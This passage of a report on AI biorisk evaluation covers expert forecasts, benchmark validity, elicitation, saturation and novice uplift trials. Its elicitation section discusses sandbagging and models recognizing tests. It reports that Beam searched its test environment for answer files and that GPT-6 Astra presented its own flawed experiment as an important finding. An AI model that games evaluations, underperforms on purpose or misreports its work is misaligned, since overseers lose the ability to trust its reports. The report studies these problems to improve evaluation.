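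The institute asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The experts then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some capability. If AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test, the median estimate rose to 1.5%, which raises expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

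Most participants, experts and superforecasters alike, didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had already matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts may still put the risk below 1.5%, even though a model has reached the milestone. People who expect a milestone to be years away may assume that a model reaching it would be formidable in other ways too. When a model reaches it early, they can reasonably decide that the test measures less than they had thought. In a survey of a different group after o3's result, the median estimate for a very similar question was again 0.3%. The definitions and samples differed a little, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But if a developer had promised to act when experts' conditional estimate passed 1%, for example, the test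 result would have triggered that commitment even though it may not have worried the experts much.

### Forecasts of the wet-lab trial

The later survey concerned the nonprofit Active Site's 2025 trial with novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of participants would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the rates that the trial's planners assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

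| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected AI to help more than it detectably did. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off. Of the 15 most accurate respondents on a wider set of questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

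The virologists look better on how much difference AI makes, which is the most important question for uplift. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double the rate. In a later analysis that pooled data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.3-fold improvement, with a plausible range of 0.7-fold to 2.4-fold. In percentage points, the two groups expected similar gains, of 10 and 8. The virologists' distinctive mistake was to overestimate beginners. Their tacit knowledge may have made them forget how hard the work is for someone who has never done it.

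It is too early to conclude that generalists forecast such things better than specialists. There were only 17 virologists and one trial, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant by the usual standard. However, the same ranking appeared in more than three quarters of the simulations that Parry and colleagues used to check it.

Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon models would answer difficult questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a novice in the lab. The first error understates the danger of AI and the second overstates it, so a developer can't fix both with a single correction. Both errors would fit a common assumption that a model able to beat virologists on a test could also coach a beginner.

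After the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the case where a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double their estimate, presumably because they think other obstacles would remain.

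Forecasts of attacks themselves are much harder to check. Adalja (2015) recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that a US commission predicted in 2008 that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. That counts somewhat against the commission's forecast, but a few years without such an attack provide little evidence about risks as small as those forecasters now debate.

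### Small panels, shared errors and interests

Recruiting more experts cancels out individual quirks but leaves the errors that experts share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average of n experts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are independent, going from three experts to 30 cuts the standard error of their average from 5.8 points to 1.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it only falls from 8.2 to 7.2. People who trained in similar laboratories and read the same papers probably have correlated errors, and the wet-lab forecasts are consistent with this, since the median forecast from 77 people was still far too high.

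The estimate can also depend on who is on the panel. Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophe than biorisk experts did, except for natural pathogens. Righetti warns that experts can reach vastly different conclusions even when they use similar models. He built a simple model of attacks by individuals or very small groups, and estimated that AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the annual probability of a resulting epidemic from 0.15% to 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. The reviewers had his report in front of them, so their estimates may be close to his because they anchored on his numbers. His own 90% range for the risk without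 such AI ran from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70.

Experts also have interests. In one of Righetti's examples of disagreement, the virologist Ron Fouchier calculated the risk of an accidental escape from his own laboratory, and Lynn Klotz, a critic of such research, disputed the calculation. Fouchier knew his laboratory better than anyone, and his stake in the answer doesn't make him wrong, but a panel made up only of people in his position would be hard to trust. Interests can also lead experts to overstate a risk. Biosecurity specialists may find it easier to raise money when the threat looks serious. A scientist may stress how difficult the work is when talking to a regulator and how easy it is becoming when talking to an investor.

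Money from AI companies creates a further conflict. Anthropic co-sponsored the wet-lab trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. Such precautions are harder to apply to red-teaming, where the result is often one person's impression. A developer that pays an expert for red-teaming should at least let the expert publish a dissenting view.

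### What structured elicitation can repair

Researchers have developed methods for collecting expert opinion that avoid some of these problems. (This is also called elicitation, but here the word means drawing judgments from people.) In a Delphi process, experts first answer separately and give their reasons. They then see a summary of the group's answers, usually without names, and revise their own. This makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others, and it can reveal that two people disagree only because they read the question differently. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on related questions with known answers.

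Neither method gives a panel knowledge that none of its members has. After Parry and colleagues' respondents had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of their forecasts for people using AI lay between 6% and 7.5%. The group's median had just been wrong by a factor of five, and models are improving fast, so this range may well be too narrow.

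Experts are also in short supply. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered domain experts the most valid source of risk estimates based on a model's capabilities, and forecasters a possible partial substitute. They also discussed using language models to simulate experts, which is promising because the models' estimates can correlate closely with people's. But a model whose estimates match those of real virologists would presumably have overestimated the novices too.

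Checking experts' judgment more often is the surest way to improve it. METR recommends recording predictions before a trial, as the forecasters did here. Developers could do the same before their own evaluations by asking each panel member to predict the result and say what result would change their view of whether the model had crossed a threshold. Over several models, these records would show whose judgment deserved more weight. They would also make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

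## Benchmark scores as evidence of dangerous capability

Benchmark suites avoid some of the problems of expert panels. Every model answers the same questions under the same scoring rule, and a developer can rerun the test on each new model in the short time before a release. Building a suite can still be expensive. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively.

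A score is a count of correct answers, whereas a capability threshold describes what people could do with the model. A developer that treats the score as evidence about the threshold makes four assumptions:

1. The tasks represent the dangerous work.
2. The testers brought out the most the model can do.
3. The model had not seen the answers beforehand.
4. The cut-off score corresponds to the threshold.

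When these assumptions fail, a benchmark score can understate a model's capability, as when elicitation is poor, or overstate it, as when answers have leaked.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits, created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. This knowledge could be used for harm as well as research, but the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the July 2026 release, which has 279 questions, 172 of them with images. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

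This scoring rule helps explain the virologists' low average of about 22%. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, they will get the whole question right 0.78⁶ ≈ 23% of the time. Someone who is right about 91% of statements will score 0.91⁶ ≈ 57%. A model that scores more than twice as high as the experts may therefore be only moderately more reliable on each statement.

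In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, and newer models have scored higher. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for its Mythos 5.1 model and two earlier ones, using both its old software for running the test and an updated version. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (models that anyone can download), tested its Beam model and 12 others on the 107 questions without images.

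| Model | Form of the test | Score | Expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Original | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic's old software | 59% | 22.1% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic's updated software | 55% | 22.1% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic's old software | 56% | 22.1% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic's updated software | 59% | 22.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's updated software | 58% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Text-only questions | 56.4% | 21.1% |
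| Beam | Text-only questions | 52% | 21.1% |

Small differences between models mean little here. Opus 5 scores higher than Mythos 5 with the old software and lower with the new, and Anthropic does not consider either gap meaningful. With 107 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about five points. But every model in the table scores more than 20 points above the experts, which is far too much to attribute to noise.

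The two developers drew different conclusions from similar scores. Anthropic conservatively treats its recent models as having CB-1 capability, while Reflection AI judged that Beam had only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons. Their policies define the risk differently and both companies used other evidence, so both judgments could be right. But a reader could not have predicted either judgment from a score between 50% and 60% alone.

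### Whether the questions represent the danger

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits, such as personality, that they couldn't observe directly. It applies just as well to "reasoning" or "biological risk" in a language model.

Many AI benchmarks are weak in this respect. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 32% compared the models with people, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages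 are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample ends in 2024.

In one of their examples, a mathematics exam bans calculators, so its questions sensibly use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still struggle with larger numbers, so its score would not predict how well the model does the same kind of mathematics elsewhere.

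The VCT compares well with most of these benchmarks because it has a narrow subject, expert authors and a human baseline. It is probably a good measure of whether a model can answer practical virology questions, but it is a problematic measure of CB-1, which is about how much a model helps people who have basic training. Reflection AI cautions that the test does not directly assess laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance.

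Anthropic has decided to retire another SecureBio test, which asks models to design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' safety screening and still work. The company is increasingly concerned that a high score is weak evidence that the designs are biologically viable. The automatic grader may reject workable approaches and accept flawed ones. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of the test's ten viruses, and Anthropic's explanation is more believable because it is giving up a result it could have presented as reassuring.

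### Getting the model's best performance

Benchmark scores can understate a model's capability when it refuses to answer. When Reflection AI ran the VCT, it marked any response that didn't match the key as wrong, including refusals. Anthropic found that its automated tests for CB-1 were prone to the same problem, so it took several of the scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safeguards. Even this version occasionally refused or did poorly on dual-use biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this was too rare to affect its conclusions.

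The software used to run and score a test can also affect the result. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from Reflection AI's answer template, and the scoring program would have counted their answers as missing if the company had not corrected for it. The number of attempts can make a much larger difference. On a version of the DNA-screening test, Beam averaged 28% per attempt, but 52% when Reflection AI took its best of three attempts at each task. The 52% score is more relevant to an attacker who can recognize the best answer, and the 28% score to a novice who cannot.

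Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) is harder to detect. Testers can look for inconsistencies, such as excellent scores in molecular biology alongside strangely poor scores in virology. But a model that underperformed equally in every subject would not show this pattern.

Sandbagging is more of a concern if models know when someone is testing them. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looked for signs of this awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and described the results in the model's *System Card* (2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic still listed two limitations: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

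A model that recognizes a capability test might try harder, as students usually do in an exam. Its score is misleading only if the model also tends to hide what it can do. Recognition is a much bigger problem for a test of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, because recognizing the test defeats its purpose.

Reflection AI read the logs of its DNA-design tests and found that several models had written about the likely grading criteria. Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched the test environment the most for information about the evaluation, and Beam looked for files that might contain expected answers. Neither found anything that helped.

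### Leaked answers

If Beam had found an answer key, its score would have been too high. Test questions in a model's training data also inflate its score, but this is harder to see. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and reused material is more likely to be in the training data.

A modest leak can raise a score substantially. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, can answer 20% of the VCT questions unaided, slightly worse than the experts. If a quarter of the questions have leaked and Heron has memorized all of those answers, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 40% and appear nearly twice as good as the experts.

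Developers can guard against leaked questions by keeping tests private, writing new questions, or checking whether a model does better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Leaks inflate scores, so they are less of a problem for a developer that wants to rule out a danger. If Heron scores 10% even with some of the answers in its training data, its real ability is lower still.

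### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it is at least 22.1%, the average for expert virologists. The cut-off is understandable, but it reflects how well virologists answered a set of questions, not how much a model would help a novice. Leading models had passed the experts' average before the 2025 wet-lab trial began, yet access to AI did not detectably help novices complete the trial's core tasks.

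Anthropic also uses two longer tests, in which a model works through a complex virology task from beginning to end. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one test and 0.87 on the other. If the first score had been 0.79, it would have fallen below the threshold, but the model would have been practically as useful to an attacker.

Such a cut-off is more useful for ruling out a crossing, because knowledge of virology is necessary for the help that CB-1 describes but not sufficient. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that Heron is above CB-1. It expects a model above the threshold to beat the experts' average 95% of the time. Because general knowledge of virology has become common among models, it expects a model below the threshold to do so 60% of the time. If Heron scores below the experts, the probability that it is above CB-1 falls to

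(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 5%.

If it scores above them, the probability rises only to

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 40%.

The low score is this informative only if the testers elicited the model's capabilities carefully. With careless elicitation, a model above the threshold might score below the experts 40% of the time, and a model below the threshold 70% of the time. The same low score would then leave a probability of about 20% that the model is above the threshold, which is too high to rule that out.

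METR notes that until recently, developers could use poor scores on biology tests to help rule out risks. They can no longer do this for leading models, because those models have overtaken experts on most of the tests. High scores are a reason to investigate further. Anthropic is suitably cautious about Mythos 5.1, saying that its automated results, together with its other evidence, support the assessment that the model "may cross" CB-1.

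### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to separate safe from dangerous levels of capability, which can happen long before they answer every question correctly. The best VCT scores in the table are still below 60%, but the leading models outscored the experts in 2025, so their results are no longer reassuring.

Models can score above the human reference on a newer test from the start. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with the kinds of virus that most worry biosecurity specialists. Reflection AI used a version from July 2026, and all 13 of its open-weight models scored at least 48%, compared with a human reference score of 31%. The top five were within one percentage point of each other.

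The recent Claude models also have similar scores on the VCT. Their knowledge of virology may have stopped improving much, or some of the remaining questions may have debatable answers, which would put the practical maximum well below 100%. The scores alone do not distinguish these explanations.

On other tests, models have reached the actual maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and acknowledges that the test can't measure anything higher. Astra's ability might be just above the level of the hardest task or far beyond it.

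The usual remedy is a harder test. But METR points out that models beat most new benchmarks within months, so a benchmark's cost per year of use is closer to that of a large trial than its initial price suggests. MCNAIR, in its outside review of Anthropic's judgment of the biological risk from Mythos 5.1, urged the company to work with third parties on new tests for CB-2. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026.

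### Scores compared with real work

Test scores can also exceed what models achieve in practice. Benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models with particular tests in mind. Epoch AI examined the size of the gap by giving models tasks from its own employees' work.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round of Epoch AI's test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they missed were often the difficult ones, so that figure overstates how close they were to replacing an employee. Epoch AI would have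 rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

One of the failures was a failure of elicitation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about what those models could do. A human evaluator could make the same mistake when testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

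*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026), published in November, included results for two newer models that were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On the real work tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

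Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ greatly at a particular kind of work, which is a good reason not to infer a specific dangerous ability from a general index. It is less clear how far the results support the broader conclusion that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do, because there were few tasks, all from one organization, and Epoch AI had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest.

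An employer's standard may also be the wrong one for judging danger. Someone planning an attack does not need a clean chart or an original idea, and might be satisfied with rough work that Epoch AI would reject. But one wrong step can make a biological project fail, even if the other 99% of the advice is excellent. A developer cannot use an average over a list of requirements to determine which of these situations it is in.

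The gap is also changing quickly. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges to measure how often AI can complete real freelance projects at a quality that a paying client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system completed 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. A developer reassured by the early result would have had to reconsider fairly soon.

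### Cybersecurity and Claude Mythos Preview

In cybersecurity, testers can often test a model on the dangerous task directly. They can put a copy of a real program on an isolated computer and ask the model to find an unknown flaw and write code that exploits it. If the code works, the model has that ability, regardless of its benchmark scores. No acceptable test of this kind exists for biological weapons, so developers have to rely on questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

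In a direct demonstration, a model may still find nothing because of poor elicitation, just as it may score low on a test. Finding a flaw shows that the model can break that program, but not necessarily that it could get into a well-defended company's network unnoticed. It would take many separate successes to establish something as broad as OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to many well-protected systems.

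Anthropic relied mainly on demonstrated ability when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. It began using an early version widely inside the company on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment, its first such review before internal use. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave a limited number of partners, including organizations that maintain important software, access for defensive work only.

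Benchmark scores played a supporting part in Anthropic's case for restricting the model. The company reported "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks", and its system card covers two standard cybersecurity tests, Cybench and CyberGym. But it explained the restriction by pointing to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, and did not cite a pass mark that the model had exceeded. It argued that this ability would help defenders if they had it first and attackers if everyone had it.

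Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, as the company states in a footnote. When Anthropic applied the policy to the model, it considered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. None of these categories covers cyberattacks, so the policy had no threshold for the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

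It is encouraging that the evidence here was clear enough to persuade a company to give up a general release. The commitments are less encouraging, because another developer, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have seen the same flaws and released the model without breaking any promise in such a policy.

Ordinary users gained access to this level of capability in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which anyone can use Fable 5.2 but organizations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The public can therefore now use a model more capable than the one Anthropic withheld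 in April. The safety of that model depends on how well its safeguards work, which neither a capability score nor a demonstrated exploit can measure.

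## Uplift studies: comparing people with and without the model

Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who do not, so they match the wording of the weapons thresholds more closely than benchmark suites do. But a good study takes months and can only use harmless tasks. Even the largest laboratory trial so far was too small to show how much AI helped.

### How an uplift study works

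Researchers first decide who should take part, because the result will apply only to similar people. They then randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the keenest AI users might all choose the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the users' keenness caused any difference in results.

The control group's tools determine what an uplift study measures. Most studies give this group the ordinary internet with AI features blocked. In a small trial of its Beam model, Reflection AI instead gave the control group Kimi K3, an existing model, to see whether Beam would help novices more. An expert scored the participants' written plans against 14 criteria, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

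That comparison makes sense for a single release decision, but a series of such trials could miss a threshold. If five successive models each raise people's success rate by 30% over the previous one, no single step looks alarming, but together they multiply the rate by 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7. OpenAI avoids this problem by defining High capability relative to the tools available in 2021, so every model is compared with the same baseline.

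Researchers also need a harmless task to stand in for making a weapon. Based on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend a task that is safe even when it goes wrong, resembles what a plausible attacker would do, and is hard enough that very few people succeed without AI. They also recommend dividing the task into parts, so that someone who fails one can still try the next, and relying more on measurements than on an observer's opinion.

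Before the study begins, researchers name a primary endpoint, the one outcome they will use to judge whether the model helped. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and emphasize the most striking one. If the model made no difference and each outcome independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Graders should not know which participants had the model. The participants themselves always know, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and knowing may affect how hard they try.

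### Absolute and relative uplift

Absolute uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates, in percentage points. Relative uplift is the ratio of the rates. If Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, raises the success rate on a hard task from 2% to 6%, the absolute uplift is 4 points and the relative uplift is threefold. If it raises the rate on an easier task from 50% to 70%, the absolute uplift is 20 points but the relative uplift is 1.4-fold.

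Absolute uplift indicates harm more directly, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. But studies measure it on a stand-in task, which is usually easier than making a weapon. A 20-percentage-point gain on the easier task is unlikely to carry over to a task at which people would otherwise succeed once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio might carry over better, although nobody has shown that it does. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's CB-1 does not specify either measure.

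Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to confuse with relative uplift. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% takes the odds from 1 to about 2.3. The odds ratio is about 2.3, even though people succeed only 1.4 times as often. When success is rare, the odds ratio and relative uplift are nearly the same.

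### Early studies of plans and a pilot in the laboratory

In the first well-known uplift studies, participants wrote plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes RAND's study, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023.

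In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, in which some participants in each group had access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the model it tested was far weaker than today's.

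The Los Alamos pilot tested laboratory work rather than plans. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five of them with OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two.

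The pilot was more useful for its observations. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model largely avoided this problem, but some users found its answers so long that reading them slowed their work. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so the success rates don't show what either group could have done without that help.

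Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift researchers should give up formal hypothesis testing and instead describe in detail how people use AI. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but it is less helpful to a developer with a capability threshold, who needs an estimate of how large the uplift is.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site's trial, which ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, was much larger. Its 153 participants were from the Boston area and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, and an independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group.

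The AI group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the automated safety filters turned off. The control group could use search engines, videos and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Neither group received a protocol. Participants were told only what to achieve, and had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four people in the control group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

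Hong and colleagues designed five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used low-risk materials and kept the tasks disconnected so that the results couldn't be combined into a dangerous virus. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself.

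Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups, so the staff who measured them could not tell who had used AI. This mattered because the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, before they knew which group the change would favor. They had concluded that the small supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic.

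The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, as reported in Active Site's summary and the paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

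Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would get at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time.

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference. This second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust their statistics for testing several tasks.

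The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones. An analysis based on the furthest step each person reached estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. AI therefore probably helped novices get started and get further, even though few of them finished.

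### How much nine successes can show

A result that isn't statistically significant is easy to mistake for evidence of no effect. The success rates in the Active Site trial have a ratio of (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79, but such small numbers leave a great deal of uncertainty. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 × e^(−1.96 × 0.65) ≈ 0.2 to 0.79 × e^(1.96 × 0.65) ≈ 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a different method and got 0.24 to 2.62. Either way, AI could have made novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

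The trial was this imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than its planners had assumed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317 people.

That is four times as many as Active Site had. Even the one-sided test used in the trial, which looks only for improvement, would need about 250. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

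The Los Alamos advice to choose a task that almost nobody can do without AI has a drawback. Such a task makes a large absolute gain easy to detect, because even ten successes would stand out against a control group with none, but it makes a modest ratio hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on a handful of people.

The trial was more informative about absolute uplift. A standard method for small samples gives a 95% interval from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. That excludes the gain of nearly 22 points that the planners had designed the trial to detect. This is good reason to think that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks.

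Hong and colleagues' 1.3-fold estimate for the core tasks comes from a pooled analysis, which uses a Bayesian model to account for each task's difficulty and each participant's skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI would make success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any improvement was about 86%. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the probability of at least a doubling was about one in eight. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. But it uses much more of the evidence and probably gives the best single estimate of uplift from that generation of models.

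### A fourfold gain on computer-based tasks

Another study tested similar models and found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices attempt eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, with or without AI, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and at SecureBio, among other institutions.

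The headline result, that these novices were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, repeats the 4.16 figure as if it were a multiple of accuracy. The uplift is substantial on either measure, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

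On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without, compared with 31.0% for experts. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. On a test of molecular biology, experts did better than novices who used AI.

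The study collected many answers from few participants. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did the long tasks, most of them one each. Only this second group was randomly assigned. Alternating cancels out differences in ability because each person serves as their own control, but ten people are a small sample of novices.

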